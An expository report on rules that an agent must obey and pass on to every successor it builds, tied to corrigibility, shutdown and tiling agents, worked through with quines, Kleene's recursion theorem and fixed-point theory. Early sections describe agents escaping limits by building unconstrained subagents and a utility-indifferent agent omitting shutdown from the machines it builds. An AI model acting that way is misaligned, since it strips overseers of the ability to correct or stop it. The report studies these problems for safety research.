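# Self-referential inheritance clauses: rules that must be passed on to every agent one builds

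## The rule, the puzzle and three ways to read it

An inheritance clause is a rule that an agent must both obey and pass on. Its general form is "obey B, and build only agents that carry this same rule". An agent here is a program that acts and may also build other programs or approve them for use. B, the base rule, covers the agent's own conduct, such as shutting down on command. "This same rule" refers to the whole sentence, so the clause is partly about itself. This raises difficulties that B alone does not. It is unclear at first sight whether such a sentence has a definite meaning, whether any agent can comply with it, and whether an agent can tell that the program it is about to build will comply too.

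These are questions of logic and the theory of computation, though most of the people who have worked on them wanted to know how far one can rely on machines that design other machines. In this report, the builder is the parent, the agent it builds or approves is its successor, and a line is a sequence of agents in which each builds or approves the next. *Tiling Agents*, an entry in the topic index of the online forum LessWrong, gives the usual name for the subject and explains that an agent "tiles" when it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn.

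### Why a prohibition seems to need the clause

Suppose a designer forbids an agent from doing X, and the agent writes and runs a second program that does X. The agent has broken no rule, because it never did X itself.

Stuart Armstrong's *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015) collects cases of this kind. An agent told to reach a goal within a fixed number of computer cycles can use those cycles to build a subagent (an agent that carries out another's task) with the same goal and no limit on cycles. Limits on energy fail in the same way. A satisficer, which stops once a result is good enough, can reach that result by creating a maximiser, which never stops. An "oracle" that must stay inside a sealed computer can plan an unsealed copy of itself without leaving it. An off switch does little if the agent has already handed its task to subagents that the switch does not reach. Armstrong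 adds that creating subagents with the same motivation is almost always a good move for an agent, whatever the motivation is. A capable agent would therefore have ordinary reasons to find the loophole.

The obvious fix, extending the prohibition by one generation to "do not do X, and do not build anything that does X", leaves a gap because the agent can still build one that never does X itself but builds a successor that does. Covering more generations gives a sequence of rules. Let R₀ be the base rule B, let R₁ be "obey B, and build only agents that obey R₀", let R₂ be "obey B, and build only agents that obey R₁", and so on. Rₙ covers the n generations after the agent's own but leaves generation n + 1 unconstrained, so no finite n closes the gap. The inheritance clause replaces the whole sequence with one rule, R: "obey B, and build only agents that obey R". However, R now appears in its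 own definition.

A designer could instead forbid building other agents altogether. This is safe and may be good enough for some purposes, but it gives up whatever the successors would have been useful for. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, considers a milder measure, a heavy penalty on creating non-compliant agents, and points out that even this can significantly lower performance on tasks where building helpers is especially effective. A flat ban would lower performance on those tasks at least as much.

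### Successors that respect the off switch

The best-known demand of this form concerns shutdown. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, which includes letting its programmers alter it or turn it off. The last of their four conditions is that the agent must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems. Corrigible reasoning, they write, should allow new agents only "if these new agents are also corrigible". This is a self-referential inheritance clause, because being corrigible includes meeting this same condition.

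The same paper's more formal list of requirements has weaker wording. There, the agent should construct successors only insofar as they "also obey shutdown commands". Read literally, this is R₁, which permits a successor that shuts down when told to but has built another agent that won't. Soares and colleagues surely meant the stronger version, but it is easy to slip from one to the other without noticing.

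Later papers explicitly make the rule refer to itself. Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, first paraphrases the demand in its one-generation form, under the heading "corrigible progeny", as a requirement that successors themselves respect shutdown commands. In the formal definition, condition C1 requires the agent to shut down on request, C2 forbids it to interfere with the switch, and C3 requires every agent it spawns to satisfy C1 to C3, including C3 itself. Hudson uses the defined term in its own definition, calling a goal "recursively corrigible" if it is corrigible and any agents that it creates an incentive to build have recursively corrigible goals.

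*Dalek* (2026), a paper on machines that take up new capabilities and change their own structure, describes a looser, related condition called "rule heredity". It requires the rules for producing a legal successor to be heritable themselves, but allows them to change between generations. The rules stay fixed during each construction, and the machine writes any revised rules into the successor, which avoids the circularity of a machine constructing itself at the same instant. A strict inheritance clause doesn't allow such changes, because it requires the same rule in every generation.

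An obedient agent may not build obedient successors unless a rule requires it to. Soares and colleagues show this with a scheme called utility indifference, which adjusts the agent's score in the event of shutdown so that the agent expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses the button. Such an agent does shut down when somebody presses it. Suppose the agent runs a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. Making the machines halt on a shutdown command sets the project back by a small amount ε. Without that feature, the machines would keep moving if the button were pressed and do damage δ, on the scale that measures how well a shutdown goes. The agent leaves the feature out, however small ε is and however large δ is, because the adjustment fully compensates it for δ, while leaving the feature out still saves ε. This result concerns one scheme, and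 other designs may do better. Demski's *Understanding Trust* (2025) starts from the same worry, that a system which begins with a desirable property may later have a motive to remove the safeguards around it.

Adding "at all costs" to the clause doesn't work either. Soares and colleagues observe that an agent under that instruction might use valuable resources to verify and reverify that it could still shut down. How many resources an agent should devote to passing on a rule is a real design question, but it is separate from the logical ones, and a toy model can leave it out.

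### The chocolate game

A second complication is defining a subagent, which Armstrong thinks is almost impossible. A corporation might be one, or an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally exchange messages. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be a work of art or a slow computer. The best definition Armstrong had found was "reactive intelligences with planning abilities", but an agent could get around it by building things that are not reactive in whatever sense the definition uses.

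The chocolate game avoids all this by stipulation. It comes from a forum user writing as cousin_it, in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017). A program X receives one of two questions:

- Would you like some chocolate?
- Here is the source code of another program, Y. Do you accept it as your successor?

X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, every program that X accepts says yes to chocolate, every program that those programs accept says yes to chocolate, and so on without end. Otherwise X is a loser. The base rule is "say yes to chocolate", and the "and so on" serves as the inheritance clause. A later section replaces the "and so on" with an exact definition in terms of chains of successors.

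A small example shows why the "and so on" matters. Let N be a program that says no to chocolate. Let M say yes to chocolate and accept N as a successor. Let L say yes to chocolate and accept only M. L and the only program it accepts both say yes to chocolate, so L satisfies R₁. But L is still a loser, because it accepts M, which accepts N, which refuses chocolate.

A program can win easily by taking the chocolate and rejecting every proposed successor, because then only its own choices matter. James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) uses the same game and states two goals that make it hard. The program should accept a broad range of successors, and every chain of successors should keep accepting the chocolate. The more programs X accepts, the more ways a distant descendant could end up refusing it.

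The game simplifies the problem by labelling each successor as a successor, supplying its complete code, and letting the agent build it just by saying yes. Solving the game would therefore make no progress on Armstrong's problem of recognising subagents in the world.

### Programs, proofs and soundness

The game relies on a few notions from logic that are simple enough but need stating once.

A program is a finite text, so we can code it as a single whole number, for instance by giving each character a number and joining the numbers in a way that can be reversed. X can then receive Y's code as input, like any other number. A program may also run for ever, for example if it counts upwards until it reaches an odd number divisible by four. In the chocolate game, a program that runs for ever on the chocolate question never outputs yes, so it is a loser. If it runs for ever on Y's code, it has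 only failed to accept Y, which does not count against it.

A formal theory T consists of axioms and rules of inference. A proof in T is a finite sequence of formulas that follows the rules, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, a mechanical procedure can decide whether any given sequence is a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which has a few axioms about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, together with the principle of induction: if a statement holds for zero, and holds for *n* + 1 whenever it holds for *n*, then it holds for every number. Because programs and the successive states of a running program can be coded as numbers, Peano arithmetic can express claims like "Y says yes to chocolate".

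T can also express claims about proofs. The logician Kurt Gödel found a way to assign numbers to formulas and proofs, now called Gödel numbering. Earlham College's *Gödel's Proof* explains that statements about numbers can then double as statements about the formal system. For example, "φ is provable in T" becomes the arithmetic statement "there is a number that codes a proof of φ in T". Logicians abbreviate this as □φ, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* reads the □ as "is provable in T". T can therefore contain theorems about what T proves.

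To find out whether φ is provable, a machine can go through all possible proofs one after another. If there is a proof of φ, the search will reach it. If there is none, the search may never end. To keep this nuisance out of the game, cousin_it gives X a provability oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether Peano arithmetic proves a given sentence. (It has nothing to do with Armstrong's oracle in its sealed computer.)

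Finally, a theory is sound if all its theorems are true. □φ means that a proof of φ exists, while φ itself might be about whether Y takes chocolate. It is always safe to go from a proof of φ in T to φ itself only if T is sound. An unsound theory might prove that Y is a winner when Y says no. Few mathematicians doubt that Peano arithmetic is sound. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* presents it as natural to want the theory itself to prove "if φ is provable, then φ" for every φ, but the theorem shows that Peano arithmetic can't do this if it is consistent.

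### What "carry this rule" can mean

X has Y's code and must decide whether to accept Y. Under the clause, X should accept Y only if Y carries the rule, and "carries the rule" can be read in at least three ways.

On the textual reading, Y carries the rule if its code contains the rule's text. The strictest version is one of cousin_it's sample programs, which says yes to chocolate and accepts Y if and only if Y has the same source code as X. Nayebi mentions a practical counterpart in which designers hard-wire a small set of core values and every spawned agent inherits them "verbatim".

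On the behavioural reading, Y carries the rule if Y and everything descended from it act as the rule demands. Payor states this in one line: X is good if and only if it accepts the chocolate and only accepts good successors.

Under the provability reading, X may accept Y only if it is provable that Y carries the rule. For example, another of cousin_it's programs says yes to chocolate and accepts Y if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that Y is a winner. Here the provability reading draws on the behavioural one, since the theory has to prove a fact about how Y and its descendants behave.

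These three readings differ. A program might contain the full text of the rule in a comment that the computer skips, and then say no to chocolate. A program that says yes to chocolate and no to every successor obeys the rule, even if its code contains none of the rule's text. If T is sound, a proof that Y wins guarantees that Y wins, but nothing so far guarantees the converse, so a parent that requires proof may reject good successors.

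### What one would want to know

The clause may not be well-defined. Payor notes that the one-line definition of "good" refers to itself before it is complete. Some self-referential sentences, such as "this sentence is false", cannot consistently be either true or false. Others, such as "this sentence is true", can be either, with nothing to decide between them. The definition of "good" seems to have the second problem. Consider a program that says yes to chocolate and accepts only exact copies of itself as successors. If we assume it is good, it accepts only good successors, so it meets the definition. If we assume it is bad, it accepts a bad successor, so it fails the definition.

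On the behavioural reading, a program that accepts nobody satisfies the rule, so the interesting case is an agent that accepts successors, preferably including its equals and improved versions of itself. The textual reading raises a different puzzle, because a program that compares Y's code with its own seems to need to contain a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. The program would seemingly have to be longer than it is.

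A parent X can run Y on the chocolate question and, if Y answers, check the answer. But whether Y accepts only winners depends on how Y responds to every possible program, and on how those programs respond to every program in turn, and no number of trial runs can cover them all. X therefore has to reason about Y in general terms. If Y chooses its successors by looking for proofs in T, and X also reasons in T, then X can trust Y's choices only to the extent that T can prove its own theorems true.

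## How a rule can contain itself: names, quines and the recursion theorem

### The rule inside the rule

Checking whether a successor carries "this same rule" requires that the phrase refer to some rule, and it is not obvious that it does. Suppose a programmer replaces the phrase with the rule itself. The result is "obey B, and build only agents that carry the rule 'obey B, and build only agents that carry this same rule'", which still contains the phrase. Each further replacement only moves the phrase one level deeper, so the process never ends.

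A finite text can't contain a complete copy of itself plus anything else, because a text of *n* characters would then have at least *n* + 1 characters. So if an inheritance clause had to quote itself in full, nobody could write one.

Philosophers first met this regress in ordinary language. In *Namely-Riders*, Slater recalls Gilbert Ryle's (1951) example of the word "heterological", which describes words that lack the property they stand for. "Long" is heterological because it is a short word. Ryle tried to unpack the claim that "heterological" is itself heterological. The claim means that the word lacks the property it stands for. But that property is the lack of whatever property the word stands for, so we have to ask again which property that is. The unpacking never reaches an actual property, so Ryle concluded that the word only seems to stand for one.

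The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross made a similar complaint about laws. He was interested in whether a clause that sets out how to amend a constitution can apply to itself. He returned to the question in the journal *Mind* in 1969 and argued that sentences referring to themselves are meaningless, whether they describe the world or lay down what people must do. Suber reconstructs the argument in *Self-Application*. Ross required that a description be replaceable by the name of the thing it describes. "The third planet from the sun bears life" meets this requirement because it can become "Earth bears life", but "This very statement is false" fails it. Suber abbreviates that sentence to TVSIF and makes the replacement, which gives "TVSIF is false". But the first three letters of TVSIF stand for "this very statement", which must be replaced in turn, giving "TVSIF-IF is false", then "TVSIF-IF-IF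 is false", and so on. Ross objected that we never find out which proposition is supposed to be false. The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called this kind of regress an "asymptotic stutter".

Suber replies that if TVSIF is a name, there is no reason to treat its first three letters as a description that needs replacing. People use names all the time without expanding them.

Hart had already defended self-referring laws in 1964, on different grounds. His example, as Suber reports it, is a provision like "Nothing in this section shall be amended, including this section". It refers to the other contents of the section as well as to itself. The reference to those other contents ends in the usual way, so the provision already has definite content for its self-referring part to refer to. Suber thinks Hart is clearly right, and says that Ross, when pressed with harmless examples such as "this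 sentence is in English", narrowed his ban to sentences that refer to nothing else definite. Ratti (2019), in *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law*, reports that philosophers have almost entirely rejected the claim that all self-referential sentences are meaningless. Some such sentences seem perfectly sound, and paradoxes can also arise among sentences none of which refers to itself.

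An inheritance clause is on Hart's side of this line as long as B has some content. "Say yes to chocolate" can be understood without the rest of the clause. Without B, only "build only agents that carry this same rule" would remain, which is much closer to what Ross had in mind. Even so, people who read a chain letter whose only instruction is to copy the letter have little doubt about what to copy.

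Self-reference can also stop a regress. Suber (1999), in *Self-Reference in Law*, gives the example of a court that has the power to decide how far its own jurisdiction extends. If it lacked that power, only another court could settle a challenge to its jurisdiction, someone could then challenge that court's jurisdiction, and so on indefinitely. The inheritance clause likewise stops the regress of rules R₀, R₁, R₂, …, each of which left the next generation unconstrained.

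### Giving the rule a name

The simplest way to avoid writing the rule inside itself is to keep the text in one place and refer to it by name. Lawyers do this constantly. Suber's *Other Selected Paradoxes and Reflexivities in Law* includes examples such as a statute that orders hotels to display "this statute" in every room and a treaty that sends violations of "this treaty" to arbitration. Two statutes may also refer to each other, so that a researcher has to go back and forth between them, but people may still be able to follow the resulting rule.

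Copyleft licences are the closest legal analogue of an inheritance clause. The best known, the GNU General Public License (GPL), lets anyone modify a program and pass the result on, provided the modified program is also released under "this License". The same condition applies to everyone who later modifies that program and passes it on. The GPL covers every generation with a finite text and never quotes itself. It has a title and a version number, its text usually sits in a separate file, and each derived program carries a notice pointing to that file.

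The analogy is imperfect because the GPL binds the people who distribute programs, and a court can interpret what it requires of them. A program depends on whatever mechanism looks up the name. Suppose every agent in a line carries the instruction "obey the rule in the file rule.txt". Anyone who edits the file changes the rule for the whole line. A successor on another computer may find a different file under that name, or no file. The GPL deliberately allows something similar. Authors can release a program under a given version "or any later version", so recipients may choose terms that nobody had written when the program came out. This is convenient for a licence, but a rule that is supposed to survive many generations of machines unchanged would then depend on something outside the machines that also has to survive.

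In the chocolate game, X has only its own code and the question it receives, so it cannot consult an outside file. To compare Y's code with a rule that refers to X's own text, X has to obtain that text by itself.

### A program that prints itself

A quine is a program that prints its own source code without reading it from outside. The University of Waterloo's course notes *Recursion Theorem* give an example in the programming language Python, only two lines long:

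```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a text template under the name s. The mark `%r` is a gap in the template that Python can fill with any piece of text, adding the quotation marks the text would have in a program. The mark `\n` stands for a line break, and `%%` becomes a single `%` when Python fills in the template.

In the second line, the expression `s % s` means "take the template s and fill its gap with s", and `print` displays the result. Python first prints the part of the template before the gap, `s =`, and then fills the gap with the template itself, quoted exactly as it appears in the source. This reproduces the first line of the program. The rest of the template is a line break and `print(s % s)`, which reproduces the second line, so the output is identical to the program.

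The program uses the same text, s, in two ways. As the template, s supplies the working parts of the output, which are outside the quotation marks. As the filling, it is inert text for Python to copy. This is also why a program can have access to its whole source without containing a complete copy, which would make it longer than itself. The quine has 40 characters, counting the line break, and the template takes up 21 of them, so the program contains just over half of its source and a way to work out the rest.

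The mathematician John von Neumann arrived at the same division in the late 1940s, while designing a machine that could build copies of itself. The machine has a constructor, which builds whatever a tape of instructions describes. If the tape also had to describe itself, the regress would return. Von Neumann solved this by using the tape twice. The constructor first reads it as instructions and builds a new machine. A separate copying device then duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and the new machine receives the duplicate.

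Moss (2023), in *Algebra of Self-Expression*, does it in English. Imagine a person with a sheet of paper who follows written instructions. Let "diag" be the instruction to take whatever is on the sheet and replace it with an order to write that text, followed by the text. If the sheet holds "sit", then diag turns it into

> write "sit", sit

Now apply diag to the word "diag". The sheet becomes

> write "diag", diag

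Someone who starts with a blank sheet and follows these instructions will first write "diag" and then apply diag to what is there, which produces the instructions they are following. Moss works out which quines exist in two small formal languages built around this operation, and thinks the result explains why quines in any language are "pretty much the same, except for inessential details". He adds that quines in Python tend to rely on inserting one piece of text into another, and that his analysis does not cover all of those.

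A program that only prints itself is a curiosity, but the method works for programs that do something else with their own code. Change the template a little:

```
s = 's = %r\nme = s %% s\nact(me, question)'
me = s % s
act(me, question)
```

After the second line, the name me stands for the complete source of these three lines. The third line hands it to a procedure called act, along with whatever question the program has received. Act can print the code, measure it, search it or compare it with other code. (If act is not built into the language, its definition has to go into the program and therefore also into the template. This makes the template longer but changes nothing else.)

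### Kleene's theorem and its proof

None of this depends on Python. The logician Stephen Cole Kleene proved the general result in 1938. Moschovakis (2010) recounts in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* that Kleene stated it in the last two lines of a section of a short paper. Here p(x) means the output of program p on input x. If p runs forever on x, p(x) has no value, and an equation between two outputs means that both have the same value or neither has one.

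**Kleene's recursion theorem.** For every computable function f of two inputs there is a program e such that, for every x,

e(x) = f(e, x).

Here f can be any function a computer can compute, even one that gives no answer on some inputs, and its first input is the code of a program. The theorem guarantees that there is a program e that computes f with e's own code as the first input.

The proof needs one tool, which logicians call the s-m-n theorem. It is the formal version of filling in a gap. There is a computable function S that takes a program p with two inputs and a value y, and produces a new program S(p, y) with one input. On input x, the new program does what p does on y and x:

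S(p, y)(x) = p(y, x).

If p adds two numbers, for instance, S(p, 5) is a program that adds five to any number. S edits the text of p without running it, so S always finishes, even if p would not. The name "s-m-n" comes from Kleene's notation, in which *m* is the number of inputs that have been filled in and *n* is the number still open.

Now take any computable f. The proof has four steps.

1. Define a function g by g(t, x) = f(S(t, t), x). In words: take a program t, fill its first input with its own code, and hand the resulting program to f together with x. A computer can do all of this, so g is computable.
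2. Let p be a program that computes g. Then p(t, x) = f(S(t, t), x) for all t and x.
3. Let e be S(p, p), which is the program p with p's own code filled in.
4. Work out what e does on an arbitrary input x. By the definition of e, e(x) is S(p, p)(x). By the s-m-n theorem, that equals p(p, x). By step 2 with p in place of t, it equals f(S(p, p), x). And S(p, p) is e, so the result is f(e, x).

This proof closely follows the Python quine. The program p corresponds to the template s, the function S to the operation `%` that fills the gap, and S(p, p) to `s % s`. The quine is the special case in which f ignores x and returns its first input, so e(x) = e.

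People tend to find the argument slippery even after checking each line. Moschovakis remarks that it has always seemed too short and tricky. He reports that when some students asked Kleene how he had found it, Kleene replied that he just "fiddled around" with the s-m-n property. Moschovakis suspects that earlier results in the lambda calculus, another model of computation, had guided Kleene.

Hartley Rogers later gave the theorem a different form, which many textbooks also call the recursion theorem. Suppose h is a computable function that turns every program into a program. Then there is a program R such that R and h(R) behave the same way on every input. R is called a fixed point of h, although R and h(R) may have different source code.

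Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, derives each form from the other in a few lines. To get Rogers' form from Kleene's, let R be the program that, on input w, obtains its own code, applies h to it, and runs the resulting program on w. R then behaves like h(R). To get Kleene's form from Rogers', take a task f and let h turn any program r into a program that performs f with r as its first argument. A fixed point R behaves like h(R), so it performs f with R as its first argument, as Kleene's theorem requires. The Ohio State University handout *What is the Recursion Theorem?* proves Rogers' form from the s-m-n theorem and then deduces Kleene's from it.

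Rogers' form holds even when h changes each program to answer no where it would have answered yes, and vice versa. A program that runs forever on every input behaves the same after this change, because it has no answers to reverse. A sentence that asserts its own falsehood leads to a contradiction if it must be either true or false, but a program can fail to answer, so the theorem can hold for every h without contradiction.

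### An agent that looks for its own text

Here is an agent for the chocolate game that obeys the base rule and accepts only successors that contain the clause, with "contain" in the textual sense:

```
Agent X, on receiving a question q:
  1. Let me be the source code of X.
  2. If q is "Would you like some chocolate?", say yes.
  3. If q is the source code of a program Y:
         if the text of Y contains me, say yes;
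         otherwise, say no.
```

Line 2 is B. Line 3 is the inheritance clause, where "me" stands for "this same rule". Only line 1 is suspicious, because it seems to assume that X can have its own source code, which is what we wanted to find out.

To see that it can, remove line 1 and let the missing text be an ordinary input called t:

```
Task f, on receiving a text t and a question q:
  If q is "Would you like some chocolate?", say yes.
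  If q is the source code of a program Y:
         if the text of Y contains t, say yes;
         otherwise, say no.
```

The function f is a routine text search that works for any t, and nothing in it refers to itself. Kleene's theorem gives a program e with e(q) = f(e, q) for every question q. This program outputs yes on the chocolate question. On the code of Y, it outputs yes if Y contains the text of e, and no otherwise. So e is the agent X, defined without circularity.

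Fenner uses the theorem throughout to justify mentioning a program's own code anywhere inside its description. He also warns against taking this shorthand too literally, because a program has to compute its own description at the start of its run, as the line `me = s % s` does in Python.

If we change "contains me" to "is identical to me", we get the strictest of cousin_it's sample programs, which accepts exact copies and nothing else. Fenner has the same program without the chocolate, a machine that accepts its own description and rejects every other input, and asks students to write one that prints "That's me!" when it meets its own source. The version with "contains" is more generous. X will accept a program with a better memory or a faster search procedure, provided that X's text appears somewhere in it intact. (It may appear there without ever running, which is a serious weakness of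 tests on text and the subject of a later section.)

Suppose Y consists of X's text plus some additions, and Y uses X's text to choose its own successors. When that part of Y computes "me", it works from the template inside it and gets X's text, not Y's. Y's successors must therefore meet the same requirement that Y did, and the founder's text is the standard for every generation. If a designer instead rebuilt the template each time so that "me" covered the whole current agent, each generation would have to include everything its parent had. Programs could then add parts but never remove any, and after many generations they would contain a lot of useless text.

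### Children that differ from their parents

A line of exact copies is of little use to anyone who hopes that successors will improve. To let each generation differ from the last, we can add a generation counter. In Python:

```
n = 0
s = 'n = %d\ns = %r\nprint(s %% (n + 1, s))'
print(s % (n + 1, s))
```

The template now has a gap for a number, `%d`, as well as the gap for the template, `%r`. The last line fills the number gap with n + 1, so the program prints a copy of itself with the first line changed to `n = 1`. That program prints one beginning `n = 2`, and so on without end. Each program in the sequence has a different first line, but all of them have the same template and last line.

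The same method works for agents. We want a line of agents X₀, X₁, X₂, … in which each obeys B, can build the next, and accepts only later members of the line. Let f be a task that takes a text t, a number n and a question q.

- If q is the chocolate question, f says yes.
- If q is a request to build something, f outputs the program S(t, n + 1).
- If q is the source code of a program Y, f says yes if Y is S(t, m) for some m greater than n, and no otherwise.

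Kleene's theorem, with the pair (n, q) in place of x, gives a program e such that e(n, q) = f(e, n, q). This e is the common core of the line. We define Xₙ as S(e, n), the core with the number n filled in. The s-m-n theorem then gives Xₙ(q) = e(n, q) = f(e, n, q). So Xₙ takes the chocolate, and when asked to build something it outputs S(e, n + 1), which is Xₙ₊₁. If S writes the number into the program where it can be read directly, Xₙ can also check whether a proposed successor belongs to the line by reading off its number m and comparing the rest with e.

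Every member of this line wins the chocolate game. Each says yes to chocolate and accepts only other members, so no chain of acceptances can lead to a program that refuses chocolate. Each member also accepts infinitely many successors that differ from it, but the differences are trivial, and Xₙ still rejects every program outside the line, including better ones.

The counter could be replaced with a map, a vocabulary or a list of things the parent has learned. It could also be replaced with a new planning procedure, so long as the core treats the procedure's output as advice and makes the decisions about chocolate and successors itself. Without that restriction, a bad planning procedure could overrule the core, and the rule would have no effect even though its text was unchanged.

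Some versions of the recursion theorem include an extra input of this kind. Moschovakis states Kleene's theorem in this form, and Fenner proves the corresponding version of Rogers' form. In Moschovakis's version, a single computable function takes any value of the extra input and produces a program that can use both that value and its own code. John Case went further in 1974, in work on generations of automata, and gave a recursion theorem for infinite sequences of programs in which each program can use the code of all the others.

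A line of programs can also form a cycle. If n + 1 is replaced by 1 − n in both places in the Python program with the counter, the program that begins `n = 0` prints the one that begins `n = 1`, which prints the one that begins `n = 0`. Moss notes that cycles can have any length, and that there are also infinite sequences of distinct programs that each print the next. The two programs in a cycle needn't resemble each other. Fenner proves a double recursion theorem, adapted from a result of Raymond Smullyan, which shows that two programs with quite different tasks can each refer to their own code and to the other's. A designer could use this theorem to pair an agent that does the work with one that inspects it, each of which would build only the other.

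A child can even be more capable than its parent. In 1964 John Myhill, studying the abstract theory of self-reproduction, showed that there are lines of machines in which each machine can prove more theorems than the one that built it. One way to set up such a line uses the counter again. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with one new axiom, the statement that Tₙ never proves a contradiction. Let machine number n print the theorems of Tₙ one after another, and build machine number n + 1 on request. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if Tₙ is consistent, it can't prove the new axiom. So if all these theories are consistent, each machine proves everything its parent does and at least one thing more. A machine can therefore contain the plans for a child that is stronger than itself. The parent can easily give its child a stronger axiom, but doing so gives the parent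 no proof that the axiom is true.

### Many solutions, including bad ones

Kleene's theorem guarantees at least one program for each task f, and in fact there are always infinitely many. Some differ only trivially, because one can pad the program p in the proof with instructions that do nothing, and each way of padding it leads to a different e.

The programs may also differ in what they do. An exercise in the online textbook chapter *The Recursion Theorem* asks for infinitely many quines that are not equivalent to one another. For each number k, let f(t, x) be the text t if x is empty, and a string of k ones if it is not. Kleene's theorem then gives a quine that prints itself on empty input and k ones on any other input, so different values of k give quines that behave differently. We therefore learn very little about what else a program does from knowing that it can reproduce its own text.

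Two agents built to the same rule can therefore fail to recognize each other if their inheritance clause is textual. Suppose two engineers agree on every detail of the task f above. One builds an agent by Kleene's proof, which gets self-reference by filling in a program's input. The other uses an alternative proof that Moss also gives, which gets it by running a program on its own code to produce another program. The two agents will almost certainly have different source code, so each looks for its own text in the other, doesn't find it, and returns "no". The engineers wrote down the same rule, but "this same rule" refers to a different text in each agent. They could avoid this by agreeing on one text for both agents to look for, which amounts to giving the rule a name after all.

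Some tasks put no constraint on what the program does. Let f(t, x) be the result of running t on x. The equation e(x) = f(e, x) then requires only that e does on x whatever e does on x, and every program satisfies it. Fenner sets a version of this as a puzzle, asking what a program built by the proof's method does. It computes its own code and runs that code on the same input, which makes it compute its own code again, and so on for ever. An agent built in this way to accept Y if and only if it accepted Y would accept nobody, because it would never reach an answer. Ross's complaint does apply to a rule like this, which only refers the reader back to itself.

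The theorem also does not favour good rules over bad ones. It holds for every computable f, including the task of refusing chocolate and accepting only programs that contain the same refusal. An agent with that task passes on its rule as reliably as X does. Moss mentions the theory of computer viruses among the theorem's applications, and a virus carries its own text very faithfully. Fenner's favourite use is to defeat predictors. Given any procedure that is supposed to predict whether programs will accept an input, he writes a program that obtains its own code, runs the procedure on it, and does the opposite of what the procedure predicts.

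## What it means to obey a rule about one's descendants

### An equation with several solutions

On the behavioural reading, an agent carries the rule if it and all its descendants act as the rule demands. If R(x) stands for "x carries the rule", the clause becomes an equation:

R(x) if and only if x obeys B, and R(y) holds for every y that x builds.

In the chocolate game, x obeys B by saying yes to chocolate, and "x builds y" means that x would say yes to y if somebody proposed y.

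The equation looks like a definition of R, but R appears on both sides. A small family of agents shows when this matters.

- Solo obeys B and builds nothing.
- Rogue breaks B and builds nothing.
- Lax obeys B but builds Rogue.
- Copier obeys B and builds only exact copies of itself.
- Heir₀, Heir₁, Heir₂, … are all different programs. Each of them obeys B, and each Heirₙ builds only Heirₙ₊₁.

Solo has no successors, so R(Solo) is true. R(Rogue) is false because Rogue breaks B, and R(Lax) is false because Lax builds Rogue. R(Copier) can be either true or false, as with the self-copying program in the first section, because the equation reduces to "R(Copier) if and only if R(Copier)". The Heirs have the same problem, even though none of them copies itself. R(Heir₀) holds if and only if R(Heir₁) does, R(Heir₁) holds if and only if R(Heir₂) does, and so on, so R holds for either all the Heirs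 or none.

This leaves two independent choices, so the equation has four solutions on this family. The agents that carry the rule could be Solo alone, Solo and Copier, Solo and all the Heirs, or Solo, Copier and all the Heirs. The equation itself gives no reason to prefer one of these to another. (If R appears on the right only inside "it is provable that", there is just one solution, as D'Agostino and Lenzi (2010), in *On Modal μ-Calculus over Finite Graphs with Bounded Strongly Connected Components*, mention, and a later section uses this.)

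### The Knaster–Tarski theorem

Of the four solutions, one is contained in all the others and one contains all the others, and this pattern is not specific to the example.

A set X of agents can be treated as a list of approved agents. Rechecking every agent against X gives a new list, F(X), of the agents that obey B and build only agents on X. X solves the equation exactly when F(X) = X, meaning that rechecking leaves the list unchanged. Such a list is called a fixed point of F.

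F is monotone, meaning that if Y contains everything in X, then F(Y) contains everything in F(X). This holds because approving more successors can't disqualify any parent. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, every monotone operator on the subsets of a given set has a least fixed point, which every other fixed point contains, and a greatest one, which contains every other. Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski proved a version for sets in 1927, and Tarski extended it to more general ordered structures in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications* (1955).

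For the proof, call a set X self-supporting if all its members obey B and build only members of X, that is, if F(X) contains X. The set containing only Copier is self-supporting, but the set containing only Lax is not. Let G be the union of all self-supporting sets.

1. G is self-supporting. Any member of G belongs to some self-supporting set X, so it obeys B and builds only members of X, which are all in G.
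2. F(G) is self-supporting too. By step 1, F(G) contains G. Since F is monotone, F(F(G)) contains F(G).
3. G contains every self-supporting set, so it contains F(G). Together with step 1, this gives F(G) = G.
4. Every solution is self-supporting, since F(X) = X, so G contains every solution.

G is therefore the greatest solution. The least solution is the set of agents that belong to every set X that contains F(X), by the same argument with the inclusions reversed.

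We can also find both solutions in stages, a standard method that *Cyclic proofs for arithmetical inductive definitions* (2023) uses for sets of numbers. To find the greatest, we start with a list of all the agents and recheck it repeatedly. The first round removes Rogue. The second removes Lax, because Rogue is no longer on the list. The third changes nothing, so the greatest solution consists of Solo, Copier and all the Heirs. To find the least, we start with an empty list. The first round adds Solo, the only agent that obeys B and builds nothing. The second adds nothing, because Copier and the Heirs all build agents that are not yet on the list, so the least solution is Solo alone.

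Building up from the empty list can take infinitely many rounds. Suppose there are countdown agents numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, all of which obey B. Agent 0 builds nothing, and every other agent n builds only agent n − 1, so agent n joins the list in round n + 1. Now take another agent that obeys B and would build any countdown agent, whatever its number. It can join only after all the countdown agents have joined, which takes infinitely many rounds, so it joins in the round after those.

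### Every line, however long

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* spells out "and so on" more directly. On its definition, x is good if every agent in every finite line starting at x obeys B, where a line may consist of x alone. The definition does not mention goodness, so it is not circular.

As Payor remarks, good agents defined in this way still satisfy the original circular condition. But four different sets satisfy that condition on the small family, so the remark doesn't establish which solution the definition picks out. The good agents are exactly the greatest solution. The proof has two halves.

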